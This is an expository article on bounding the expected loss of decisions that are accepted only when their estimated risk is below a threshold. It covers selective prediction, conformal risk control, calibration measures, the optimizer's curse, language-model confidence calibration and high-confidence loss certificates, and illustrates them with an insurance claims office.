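# Bounding the expected loss of decisions accepted only when their estimated risk is low

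## The accept-or-fall-back rule and the losses it is judged by

An accept-or-fall-back rule starts from a proposed decision and an estimate of its risk. If the estimate is at or below a fixed limit, the user acts on the proposal. Otherwise the user takes a safe default action whose loss is known in advance. A classifier that abstains on hard inputs works this way, as does a hospital that uses a prediction only when it looks reliable. Statisticians and engineers have studied such rules since the 1950s, mostly under the names "reject option" and "selective prediction". The main question is how large the loss will be on average, given that the risk estimate may be wrong and nobody sees the loss until after the decision.

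For example, an insurer's claims office might use an automated system to assess each claim and propose a payout, which the office can either accept or pass to a human reviewer. The *loss* L measures how bad an accepted assessment is, from 0 (the right payout) to 1 (the worst error the office counts). The office learns L later, through an audit or an appeal, if at all. Human review is the *default action*. Its *default cost*, C = 0.2 on the same scale, covers the reviewer's time, the delay to the customer and the mistakes that reviewers still make.

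Each assessment comes with a *risk score* R, where lower means safer. The score may estimate the loss, set an upper limit on it, or only rank claims from safer to riskier, and the available guarantees depend heavily on which it does. The office accepts when R is at or below a *threshold* t. Q is 1 for an accepted claim and 0 for a reviewed one. The *acceptance rate* p is the probability that Q = 1, and the loss on any claim is QL + (1−Q)C.

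*Certified Decisions* (Andrews and Chen, 2025) uses the same formula for a decision-maker who takes advice from an analyst and can fall back on a safe action. Its simplest rule sets the threshold at the default cost, t = C, and its R is a P-certificate, an upper limit on the loss that holds with probability at least 1 − α. The claims office could likewise set t = 0.2, though another threshold may work better if its goal or kind of score is different.

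To choose a threshold from evidence, the office needs a *calibration set*, which consists of past claims with known losses that were not used to train the system. It also needs a reason to think the next claim will resemble them. The usual assumption is that the old claims and the new one are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are draws without replacement from a finite pool (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). Exchangeable cases all have the same distribution, but they may depend on one another. A new policy wording or a season of storms can break the assumption.

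### From the reject option to certified decisions

The early theory assumed that the designer knew the distribution of cases. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described an optimal rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems and related the error rate to the rejection rate. According to *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019), Chow's initial 1957 paper had already derived the best rule both for a fixed penalty per abstention and for a cap on the abstention rate.

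Accepting a claim with features x has an expected loss of r(x), and reviewing it costs C. The office therefore minimises its expected loss by choosing the smaller of the two for each claim, which is the fixed-cost rule. With C = 0.2, it accepts a claim whose expected loss is 0.15 and reviews one whose expected loss is 0.25. At exactly 0.2, both options have the same expected loss.

C is often hard to set with confidence. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver: it is hard to say how bad a needless handover is relative to a driving error. A designer can instead cap the average loss among accepted cases and accept as many as possible under that cap, or fix a minimum acceptance rate and minimise that average loss. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject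 option classifiers*, proved that both problems have the same form of solution as the problem with a fixed C. The best rule accepts when r(x) is below some threshold, rejects when it is above, and randomises at the threshold where necessary.

The three problems can have the same solution. Suppose half of all claims have an expected loss of 0.01, a quarter have 0.10 and a quarter have 0.50. An office with C = 0.2 accepts the first two groups. An office that cannot agree on C, but requires accepted claims to average no more than 0.04, accepts the same groups, because (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.10) / 0.75 = 0.04. So does an office that wants to accept three quarters of its claims at the lowest possible average loss. In the second office, the riskiest accepted claims have an expected loss of 0.10, well above the 0.04 average, because the threshold limits the expected loss of each accepted claim and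 the safer claims lower the average.

All of this requires knowing r(x), which no real office does. Much of the later work looks for guarantees that do not need it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the term *selective classification* and studied which combinations of accuracy and acceptance rate a learner can guarantee under an unknown distribution. They assumed a noise-free setting, where some classifier available to the learner labels every case correctly. Geifman and El-Yaniv dropped that assumption. They took a trained network with any confidence score and used labelled examples to choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted cases below a target. On ImageNet, a large photo-classification benchmark, they counted an error when the true label was not among the network's five best guesses.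 They guaranteed an error rate of 2% with probability 99.9% while answering almost 60% of the test images.

Conformal methods, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, assume little more than exchangeability. The first of these methods bounded the probability of a miss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the approach to the expected value of any bounded loss that can only fall as the system becomes more conservative. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (February 2026) separated the proof into two steps, showing that such a loss makes the procedure stable and that stability implies the bound. Other stable procedures can therefore have a guarantee too. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (October 2026) used e-values to construct an improvement to any valid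 procedure of this type. E-values are non-negative statistics whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

Andrews and Chen approached the problem from econometrics in a paper first circulated in February 2025 and revised in October 2026. They treat statistical inference as a way to attach guarantees to recommended actions, and ask what such a guarantee is worth to someone who cannot check the analysis. Their set-up is the closest to the claims office because the loss includes the known cost of the safe alternative.

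### Counting the loss

An office can average its losses in different ways, and the figures can be far apart. *Total loss*, E[QL + (1−Q)C], is the expected loss over all claims, counting C for each one sent to review. *Accepted loss per case seen*, E[QL], also averages over all claims but leaves out the cost of review. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call it marginal deployment risk. *Loss per accepted case*, E[L | Q = 1], averages over only the accepted claims, and most of the selective-classification literature calls it selective risk.

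The acceptance rate links them. A reviewed claim contributes nothing to QL. An accepted claim contributes its loss, which averages E[L | Q = 1], and a share p of claims are of this sort. Hence

E[QL] = p · E[L | Q = 1].

Total loss adds the default cost for the remaining share 1 − p:

total loss = p · E[L | Q = 1] + (1 − p)C = C + p(E[L | Q = 1] − C).

Suppose the accepted loss per case seen is 0.02. Over 1,000 claims, the accepted assessments then produce a total loss of 20 units. If the office accepted 500 claims, the average loss per accepted claim is 0.04. If it accepted only 50, the average is 0.4, which is twice the loss from a human review.

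| Acceptance rate p | Accepted loss per case seen | Loss per accepted case | Total loss (C = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.21 |

Sending every claim to review would give a total loss of 0.2. The office in the first row has a much lower loss than that, while the office in the last row would have had a lower loss with the automated system switched off. This is because, by the second formula, the rule beats the default exactly when the loss per accepted case is below C. For an accepted loss of 0.02 per case seen, that requires an acceptance rate above 0.02 / 0.2, or 10%.

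If losses are at most 1, the accepted loss per case seen cannot exceed the acceptance rate p. An office that accepts 2% of its claims therefore meets a budget of 0.02 even if every accepted assessment has a loss of 1. One can tell little about the quality of the accepted decisions from a bound on this quantity without also knowing the acceptance rate. If β bounds the accepted loss per case seen, then β/p bounds the loss per accepted case, so computing the second bound requires a known lower bound on p.

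Accepted loss per case seen is still the right quantity for a fixed budget. If the insurer has set aside a sum for automated errors and expects a known number of claims, it cares about the total loss, regardless of whether many small errors or a few large ones caused it. In one of Bai and Jin's examples, 50 patients at a hospital await predictions each day. Bounding this quantity limits the expected total squared error of the day's accepted predictions.

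To make a promise about the accepted claims themselves, the office needs to bound the loss per accepted case. A regulator, for example, may require automated assessments to be accurate wherever the office uses them, however few it accepts. Bai and Jin give the example of a drug discovery laboratory that wants to limit the average cost wasted per compound it chooses to develop. This ratio is harder to control than the accepted loss per case seen, which never falls when the threshold is raised, because each newly accepted claim adds a loss of zero or more. The average over accepted claims may move either way. It also has no value when the office accepts nothing, and Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, leave it undefined in that case. They argue that a deployer needs simultaneous bounds on the loss per accepted case, the acceptance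 rate, and a measure of usefulness equal to the value of accepted outputs minus a penalty for abstaining.

Total loss is the natural quantity for a comparison with always using the default, which has a loss of exactly C. It is also the quantity that Andrews and Chen bound. Using total loss requires a believable C, because an office that sets C too high will find that almost any automation looks worthwhile.

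### Averages within a batch

Offices often handle claims in batches, such as a day's post, and may want to limit the average loss among the claims accepted from each batch. Some batches contain no accepted claim, which leaves nothing to average. The convention is to count such a batch as zero. Bai and Jin call the expected value of this batch average *selective deployment risk*. For a batch of m claims it is

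E[ (sum of the losses of accepted claims) / max(1, number accepted) ].

The definition generalises the *false discovery rate*, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg introduced in 1995 for scientists who test many hypotheses at once. That rate is the expected share of reported findings that are false, counted as zero when nothing is reported. The two definitions coincide if the reported findings are the accepted claims and L is 1 for a wrong assessment and 0 for a right one. Accepted loss per case seen is related to the type-I error rate, the probability that a single test gives a false alarm.

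Batches with no accepted claim count as zero, which can pull the expected batch average well below the average loss per accepted claim. For independent claims and a fixed threshold, the expected batch average is E[L | Q = 1] × (1 − (1−p)^m), where the second factor is the probability that the office accepts at least one claim. The bad office from the table has p = 0.05 and an average loss of 0.4 per accepted claim. With ten claims per batch, about 60% of batches contain no accepted claim, and the expected batch average is only 0.16. With a single claim it is 0.02, the accepted loss per case seen, and with 100 claims it is just under 0.4. Bai and Jin also note that the batch average approaches the loss per accepted case for very large batches. For an office with small batches and a low acceptance rate, a bound on the expected batch average does not guarantee the same bound on the expected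 loss per accepted claim.

### Guarantees on average and guarantees with high probability

The office picks its threshold using one calibration set, and a different set of past claims would have led to a different threshold. Some guarantees average over this variation. For example, *Conformal Risk Control* bounds the expected loss on the next case by the budget β, where the expectation is over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case. Geifman and El-Yaniv give a stricter guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the threshold they obtain has a true loss per accepted case within the target.

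The gap is easiest to see in a simpler task. From 99 past claims, the office wants a limit that the loss on the next claim will exceed with probability at most 0.1. Split conformal prediction, the basic conformal method, uses the 90th smallest of the 99 past losses. Over repeated draws of past and new claims, the new loss exceeds the limit 10% of the time. But the office will use one limit for years. For independent claims with no tied losses, the formula in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues implies that the long-run rate at which losses exceed that one limit follows a Beta(10, 90) distribution, with mean 0.1 and standard deviation about 0.03. Roughly 46% of sets of 99 past claims yield a limit that losses exceed more than 10% of the time. With 999 past claims, the standard deviation falls to just under 0.01, but the rate is still nearly as likely to be above 10% as below it.

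An office that wants 95% confidence in its own limit can get it by choosing a more cautious one. With 99 past claims, it takes the 95th smallest loss instead of the 90th. This raises the limit, so fewer claims fall under the threshold.

Experiments show the same spread. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues applied conformal risk control to a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, with a budget of 0.1 for the average fraction of polyp pixels missed. They used 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images and 781 test images. The missed fraction averaged 0.0987, so the guarantee on the average held, but the standard deviation across splits was 0.0114. If the results were spread roughly symmetrically, more than two in five splits exceeded 0.1. Part of the spread comes from the small number of test images in each split.

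Either type of guarantee implies a weak form of the other. If the accepted loss per case seen is at most β on average over calibration sets, then by Markov's inequality at most one calibration set in ten can produce a threshold whose true loss exceeds 10β. For a budget of 0.02, that limit is 0.2, which is too loose to be much use. Conversely, if the true loss is at most β except with probability δ, and no loss exceeds 1, then the average over calibration sets is at most β + δ(1 − β). With β = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 this is 0.069, so an office that needs an average of 0.02 would do better to bound the average directly.

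The average guarantee of split conformal prediction requires only exchangeability, while the high-probability version requires independent draws from one distribution. This is because the empirical distribution of the calibration losses must approach the true distribution as the sample grows, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that exchangeability alone does not ensure this.

### Why no guarantee covers a single claim

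A customer whose claim the office has just accepted can learn very little about that claim from the guarantee. Among 100 accepted cases, an average loss of 0.04 could come from 96 perfect assessments and four very bad ones, and the customer's claim could be one of the four. Raising 1 − δ does not help, because δ accounts for the chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set, not for differences between claims.

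The average loss over all accepted claims can also differ from the average for claims of the customer's own type. Suppose that 90% of accepted claims concern cars, with an average loss of 0.01, and 10% concern floods, with an average loss of 0.31. The overall average is again 0.04, but the average for flood claims is far higher, and higher than it would be under human review.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the distribution, no useful method can give a guarantee for every exact combination of features. Their result applies at least where features vary continuously, so that no exact combination has a positive probability. Suppose a method gives an upper limit on the loss that is right 90% of the time for each combination of features, under every possible distribution of claims. For any one combination, there is a second distribution, almost identical to the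 real one, with a tiny extra chance of producing exactly that combination together with the maximum loss of 1. Under the second distribution, a claim with those features is certain to have a loss of 1, so the method must set its limit for that claim at 1 at least 90% of the time. A calibration set of ordinary size would almost never differ between the two distributions, so the method must behave the same way under the real one. This holds for every combination, so the limit is 1 for every claim at least 90% of the time, and an office with a threshold of 0.2 would send nearly every claim to review.

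The office can still get guarantees for a modest number of groups by sorting claims into cars, homes and floods and computing a separate limit from each group's past claims. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee then holds within every group, again on average over calibration sets. Each group needs enough past claims, because at the 90% level a group with fewer than nine gets only the trivial limit of 1, and all its new claims go to a reviewer.

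## Bounding the loss with a calibrated risk estimate

In the simplest case, the risk score R estimates the loss L, so a claim with R = 0.15 should have an expected loss of 0.15. The score is calibrated if, for every r, claims that score r have a mean loss of r, or E[L | R = r] = r.

With a calibrated score, the loss per accepted case cannot exceed the threshold. To see why, average the losses of accepted claims in two stages, first among claims with the same score and then across scores. The first stage gives the score itself, so

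E[L | R ≤ t] = E[ E[L | R] | R ≤ t ] = E[R | R ≤ t] ≤ t.

The office can compute E[R | R ≤ t] before it learns any of the new losses. If half of the accepted claims score 0.02 and half score 0.16, it should expect an average loss of 0.09.

The same substitution shows where to put the threshold. Total loss is C + E[(L − C)Q], and because Q depends only on R, calibration allows R to replace L:

total loss = C + E[(R − C)Q].

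The minimum is at t = C, by the same reasoning as for the fixed-cost rule, and no other rule that uses only R does better.

Doctors face the same problem when they use a predicted risk to decide whom to treat. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, trace the cost-based treatment threshold to work by Pauker and Kassirer in 1975, and prove that with a perfectly calibrated predictor no other fixed threshold has a higher expected benefit. Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, consider a classifier that either names a label or answers "I don't know", with a loss of 0 for a right label, 1 for a wrong one and a fixed amount for abstaining. They prove that its confidence is calibrated if and only if, for every abstention loss and every cutoff, the average loss computed from the confidences matches the true average loss.

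A calibrated score is not necessarily useful. If the average loss over all claims is 0.15, an office could score every claim 0.15 and be perfectly calibrated. With C = 0.2, the office would accept every claim, including those that a more discriminating score would have sent to review.

### When the score is wrong

Real scores are never exactly calibrated. Write m(r) = E[L | R = r] for the true mean loss of claims that score r. Then

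E[L | R ≤ t] = E[R | R ≤ t] + E[m(R) − R | R ≤ t].

The loss per accepted case is the mean accepted score plus the mean error among accepted claims. If m(r) exceeds r by at most ε at every accepted score, the mean error is at most ε and the loss per accepted case is at most t + ε.

Often the office knows only that the error is small on average. Suppose that |m(R) − R| averages at most ε over all claims. The accepted claims cannot contribute more than the whole of that average, so E[(m(R) − R)Q] ≤ ε. Dividing by the acceptance rate gives

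E[L | R ≤ t] ≤ t + ε/p.

With ε = 0.02 and t = 0.2, the bound is 0.24 for an office that accepts half its claims. If the office accepts a tenth, the bound is 0.40, twice the cost of human review. If the error were limited to 0.02 at every accepted score, the bound would be 0.22 in both cases.

Total loss can exceed the figure computed from the scores by at most ε, with no division by p. When t = C, that figure is at most C, so in the example the rule can be worse than reviewing everything by at most 0.02, however few claims the office accepts. No other threshold can improve on t = C by more than ε, because moving the threshold helps only with claims whose score and true mean loss lie on opposite sides of C, and the gain on those claims is no larger than the error in their scores.

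### Only underestimates below the threshold break the guarantee

The guarantee on accepted claims can fail only if scores at or below t understate the risk. If those scores overstate it, the average loss on accepted claims is lower than the office expects. For claims above t, overstating the risk makes the office pay for some needless reviews, while understating it changes nothing because a reviewer handles those claims anyway.

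The average error can be small despite such underestimates. Suppose 90% of claims score 0.40 and have a mean loss of exactly 0.40, while the other 10% score 0.05 and have a mean loss of 0.25. The average error over all claims is only 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.02. But with t = 0.2 the office accepts only the second group, whose mean loss of 0.25 is more than review would cost.

Rothblum and Yona found a similar case in medicine. They fitted a model to trial data on 2,159 people with traumatic brain injury to predict death within six months. The model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had had low blood oxygen. For that group, at some treatment thresholds, following the model was worse than treating everyone or no one.

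An office that must keep the loss per accepted case at or below C, and trusts its score to within ε at every level, can lower the threshold to t = C − ε. With C = 0.2 and ε = 0.02, it accepts claims with scores up to 0.18 and misses some that were probably worth accepting.

Rothblum and Yona chose a different goal, which counts needless treatment as well as missed treatment. They looked for the threshold with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much the expected loss exceeds that of the best threshold in hindsight. In the terms used here, with losses of 0 or 1, they leave the threshold at C whenever C lies between ε and 1 − ε, because errors in either direction could then do equal harm. Outside that range, the threshold moves. With C = 0.03 and ε = 0.04, their formula gives t = 2C − ε = 0.02. The true risk at that score could be anywhere from 0 to 0.06, so the expected loss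 from accepting could be up to 0.03 higher or lower than the loss from reviewing. In the brain-injury data, a conservative threshold of this kind, designed for an average error of 0.2, removed the harm to the low-oxygen group. But when the model had plenty of training data, assuming so large an error gave up much of the model's benefit.

### Measuring the error where it matters

For one threshold fixed in advance, the office can average L − R over the calibration claims that score at or below it. With 400 such claims, a mean gap of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.01, so the true gap probably lies between 0.01 and 0.05. The office could also average L itself, which doesn't require a calibrated score, and methods that set thresholds for uncalibrated scores start from that idea. A calibrated score, however, works for every threshold and default cost at once.

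Most published evaluations instead report the *expected calibration error* (ECE). Its exact form is the average of |m(R) − R| over all cases, which is the quantity that ε limits in the t + ε/p bound. In practice, researchers group cases by score into bins, often ten of equal width, take the absolute gap between mean score and mean loss in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in its bin.

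Binning can hide errors. Suppose a bin runs from 0.1 to 0.3, half its claims score 0.15 with a mean loss of 0.25, and half score 0.25 with a mean loss of 0.15. The bin's mean score and mean loss are both 0.20, so its measured error is zero. But an office with t = 0.2 accepts only the first half and loses an average of 0.25 per claim. Noise can also make the measured error positive when the score is perfectly calibrated. Suppose losses are 0 or 1 and ten narrow bins each hold 100 claims with scores near 0.2. Chance alone moves each bin's mean loss up or down by about 0.03, and these deviations do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values.

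More data does not fully solve the problem. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, proved that no method can guarantee a low exact ECE for every distribution unless the scores it produces mostly take a limited number of distinct values. When scores are continuous, no two claims share a value. If 1,000 claims have slightly different scores near 0.2, and 200 of them had a loss of 1 and the rest a loss of 0, the data fit two explanations equally well. Each score could carry a 20% chance of a loss, in which case the ECE is near zero. Or those 200 exact scores could always mean a loss and the other 800 never do, in which case the ECE is about 0.32.

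An accept-or-fall-back rule does not need to tell them apart, because it treats all scores below the threshold alike. Rossellini and colleagues therefore proposed *cutoff calibration error*, the largest value over all intervals I of

| E[(L − R) · 1{R in I}] |,

where 1{R in I} is 1 for scores in the interval and 0 otherwise. If this is at most ε, then the accepted region, which is itself an interval, has a mean error of at most ε/p. The t + ε/p bound thus survives with a weaker condition that data can test. The office can estimate the measure by computing the same expression on its calibration set, though the proven error margin is wide. For 95% confidence it is about 22.4/√n, so a margin of 0.02 would take some 1.3 million claims. For a single fixed threshold of 0.2, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of bounded quantities, needs about 5,400.

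Being close to a calibrated score is not enough. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of claims have a loss of 1 and score 0.74, while the rest have a loss of 0 and score 0.76. A score of 0.75 for every claim would be calibrated, so the distance to the nearest calibrated score is at most 0.01. Yet a threshold of 0.75 accepts every bad claim and reviews every good one, and the cutoff error is about 0.2.

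The choice of measure also affects how to recalibrate a score. *Isotonic regression* fits a rising step function from old scores to observed losses, and Rossellini and colleagues proved that its cutoff error shrinks towards zero as the calibration set grows. *Platt scaling* fits a logistic curve, so the resulting score can remain miscalibrated even with unlimited data if the true relationship has another shape.

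Other measures of calibration are based on the decisions that forecasts inform. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studied forecasts that give a full probability distribution for a quantity such as the length of a hospital stay. A hospital might use such a forecast to schedule a new patient if a current one will probably leave within three days. Forecasts calibrated on average over all patients understated the loss from some threshold rules like this one and overstated it for others. The paper proved that predicted losses are correct for all such rules if and only if the forecasts are calibrated separately on each side of every cutoff.

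Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, measure how much a decision-maker loses by trusting forecasts without correcting them. In one of their examples, forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 have true frequencies of 0.2 and 0.8. If these were risk scores and C were 0.5, the office would correctly accept the first group and review the second. If C were 0.3, it would wrongly review the first group and lose an extra 0.1 per claim. A measure of this type shows whether t = C is a good threshold, but not whether the office's announced loss is correct. With C = 0.5, the announced loss for accepted claims would be double the true one, even though the decisions would be right.

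### The optimizer's curse

An automated system may consider several payouts for the same claim, estimate the risk of each and propose the one with the lowest estimate. The selected estimate is then too low on average, even if every estimate was unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and described how it affects decision analysts who rank options by estimated value.

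The lowest estimate is never above the estimate for the truly best option. On average, it is therefore no higher than the best option's true loss, which is no higher than the true loss of the chosen option. This average is strictly below the chosen option's true loss whenever noise sometimes changes which option has the lowest estimate.

Suppose three possible payouts each have a true expected loss of 0.25, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation 0.06. The lowest of three such errors averages −0.85 standard deviations, so the lowest estimate averages about 0.20. With a threshold of t = 0.2, a single payout would pass by chance about 20% of the time. The lowest of three estimates would pass 49% of the time, and the lowest of thirty would almost always pass, even though every accepted payout still has an expected loss of 0.25.

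The effect weakens when the options' true values differ, because the same option then tends to be chosen whatever the noise. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to their paper shows that it weakens more slowly than they first reported. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation of noise apart, the average disappointment is 0.54 standard deviations, not the 0.22 originally reported. At two standard deviations apart, it is 0.21 instead of 0.05.

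A system with only one proposal per claim can have the same problem, since the office still chooses between accepting and reviewing. Gelman (2026) describes this form of the problem in *The optimizer's curse*. Someone picks the better-looking of two options in each of many situations, then averages the estimated payoffs of the picks. That average is too optimistic, even though the picks may be sensible. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) collected 55 papers on data-driven decisions from a leading management journal and found that all but two had evaluated their policies by a method subject to this error.

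This is consistent with the bound for calibrated scores, because an unbiased estimate need not be calibrated. An estimate is unbiased if, among decisions with the same true loss, the estimates average out to that loss. It is calibrated if, among decisions with the same estimate, the true losses average out to that estimate. Selecting decisions by their estimates preserves calibration but not unbiasedness.

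Smith and Winkler use Bayes' rule to turn the first kind of estimate into the second. The office combines a prior distribution for the true expected losses with each noisy estimate. Suppose true losses vary around 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.06, the same as the noise. The best revised estimate is halfway between the raw estimate and 0.30. If the lowest raw estimate is 0.18, it becomes 0.24, and the office sends that decision to review. If the prior and the noise model are right, the revised figure is the expected loss given all the estimates, so picking the lowest revised figure introduces no new bias.

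When the noise differs between options, this *shrinkage* can also change which one has the lowest estimated risk. Under the same prior, a raw estimate of 0.20 with a noise level of 0.02 becomes 0.21. A raw estimate of 0.17 with a noise level of 0.10 becomes 0.27, so the option that looked safer now has the higher estimated risk.

Readers of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay that recommends the method, objected that it is unclear where the prior should come from. If true losses in the example centre on 0.40, the revised figure of 0.24 is still too low and should be 0.29. Hierarchical models, which Gelman recommends, estimate the prior from the whole collection of cases, but this works only if the new cases are of the same kind as the old ones. The office can avoid a prior by running past claims through the same selection process and recalibrating the winning scores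 against their actual losses. It must repeat this if the system starts to compare thirty payouts instead of three. Others have built confidence intervals that allow for the selection, including Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) in *Inference on Winners*.

### How well calibrated language models are

A risk score can come from a language model's stated confidence in its answer or from the probability it assigns to the answer's words. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, the score is one minus the confidence. Several groups measured the calibration of such scores in 2026, but newer models have since replaced the ones they tested.

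In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study of 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, the average predicted loss was 0.12 and the average actual loss was 0.21.

One of their question sets varied the difficulty of a single task. A model guessed a person's age at death from sex and current age, and gave the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The researchers computed the true probability from official US life tables. On average, the models were overconfident for the one-year range, with 34.2% confidence against a true probability of 9.6%, and underconfident for the 20-year range, with 80.5% against 92.0%. Models sold as reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037 on this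 task, compared with 0.150 for ordinary chat models.

Overconfidence on the hardest questions would do little harm under a rule with t = 0.2, because the average risk score there is about 0.66 and most of those answers would go to review. On the easiest questions, the average score is just under 0.2 and the true loss is 0.08, so the score overestimates the risk, which is the safer error. These are averages over many models and questions, and a particular model can be badly wrong on the answers with its lowest risk scores.

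ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, found one. They put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. The questions covered spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, the recall of single words from books, and facts that the models could not know. ECE with ten bins ranged from 0.067 for GPT-5 at its standard setting to 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's stated confidences were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and they had little relation to whether its answers were right. A threshold of 0.2 would accept the high-confidence group. If confidence carried no information at all, about 45% of those answers would be wrong, since the model's overall accuracy was 55%.

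Even the lowest ECE in that study, 0.067, gives a weak guarantee by itself. With ε = 0.067, the term ε/p is 0.13 when the rule accepts half the answers and 0.67 when it accepts a tenth. The actual loss could be far lower, but finding out would require measuring the error among accepted answers. The most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was right 82.7% of the time but had an ECE of 0.086, higher than several less accurate models had.

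Training a model to follow instructions seems to make its confidence less reliable. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared six open-weight models before and after this training, using the probabilities they assigned to each answer option on a standard set of exam questions. ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 before instruction training, and between 0.11 and 0.42 afterwards with the models in their usual chat format. These figures cover all four options for each question, including those the model would not have chosen, so they do not directly measure the error among accepted answers.

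The same researchers then asked the trained models how likely a given answer was to be correct, presenting it as either the model's own or the user's. Depending on how the researchers asked, the models' confidence was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer was presented as their own. An office that has one model both propose a decision and score its risk can therefore expect the risk scores to be too low. Presenting the proposal as someone else's reduced the bias without retraining.

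Some models may already contain a better score. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple linear readout of a model's internal activity gives a well-calibrated estimate of its accuracy, while its stated confidence follows an almost unrelated direction in that activity. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate substantially lowered the calibration error. For any score, however, a calibration figure applies only to the mix of questions used to measure it. Michael and colleagues' results suggest that the same model would be more overconfident on harder questions.

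## Bounding the loss with a high-confidence limit on each decision

A calibrated score is hard to verify, and an office that knows only its average error gets a weak guarantee when it accepts few claims. An analyst can instead attach to each proposed payout an upper limit on its loss, and state how often such limits fail. Andrews and Chen call the limit R a *P-certificate* if

P(L ≤ R) ≥ 1 − α

under every state of the world that the analyst considers possible. With α = 0.05, the loss exceeds its limit at most 5% of the time.

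A certificate gives an upper limit on the loss rather than a forecast of it. A claim with R = 0.2 may have an expected loss of only 0.05, and an analyst who always reports R = 1 is never wrong, because no loss exceeds 1. In Andrews and Chen's setting, the loss depends on a fixed unknown quantity, such as the effect of a job training programme, and only the data are random. For the claims office, the claim and its loss are random too. The bounds below hold in both settings.

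### Building a certificate from a confidence set

Suppose the analyst has a confidence set for the right payout, meaning a range, computed from data, that contains the right payout with probability at least 95%. For one claim, the range runs from £900 to £1,200, and every £100 of error in either direction adds 0.1 to the loss. The analyst proposes the payout whose worst possible loss over the range is smallest. This is the midpoint, £1,050, where the worst loss is R = 0.15. The loss cannot exceed 0.15 if the right payout is in the range, so the certificate can fail only if the right payout is outside it.

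The best proposal depends on the loss as well as the range. If the loss per pound is twice as large for underpaying as for overpaying, the best proposal rises to £1,100, and its worst loss is 0.2 whether it overpays or underpays. An analyst who does not know how the office weighs the two errors can report the range and let the office choose the proposal.

Andrews and Chen prove that every P-certificate can be matched or improved in this way. Take any proposal with a valid certificate, and collect all the values of the unknown quantity at which the proposal's loss would be within its limit. The true value is in this collection exactly when the certificate holds, which has probability at least 1 − α. The collection is therefore a confidence set. The original proposal's worst loss over the set is at most its certificate, so the action with the smallest worst loss has a certificate at least as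 low, whatever the data. (If no action attains the minimum, some action comes as close to it as the analyst likes.)

Suppose an analyst proposes £1,000 with R = 0.2, and overpaying and underpaying by the same amount cause the same loss. Under that limit, the right payout could be anywhere from £800 to £1,200. But if the policy caps payouts at £1,100, the range ends there, and the analyst can propose £950 with R = 0.15.

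Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues published a related theorem in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025), less than three weeks before the first version of Andrews and Chen's paper, which reached its result independently. They work with prediction sets, which contain a new case's outcome with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over cases. For a user who wants the highest average guaranteed utility, they prove that searching over all policies and guarantees gives the same optimum as optimizing the prediction sets and then choosing the action with the best worst case in each set. Both papers' proofs turn a limit on the loss back into a set. Andrews and Chen's comparison is stronger in one respect, because the improved certificate is at least as low as the original for every possible dataset, not just on average.

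The theorem does not specify which confidence set to use, and most problems have many sets that no other set improves on. One exception is a problem in which the unknown is a single number and a higher value never increases the loss. Andrews and Chen show that if a best one-sided confidence limit exists for that number, it also gives the best certificate. For a training programme whose estimated benefit is normally distributed, the resulting rule at α = 0.05 is to recommend the programme if the estimate is more than 1.645 standard errors above zero.

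If the action affects the outcome, the analyst needs a separate prediction set for each possible payout. A low offer, for example, may provoke an appeal that a higher one would have avoided. Even if each set is right 95% of the time, the set for the chosen payout may be right less often, because a set that is wrongly narrow makes its payout look safe, and the analyst is then more likely to choose it. With three payouts, the failure rate could be as high as 15%. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) makes this point and requires coverage for the chosen action before treating the worst case as a valid certificate.

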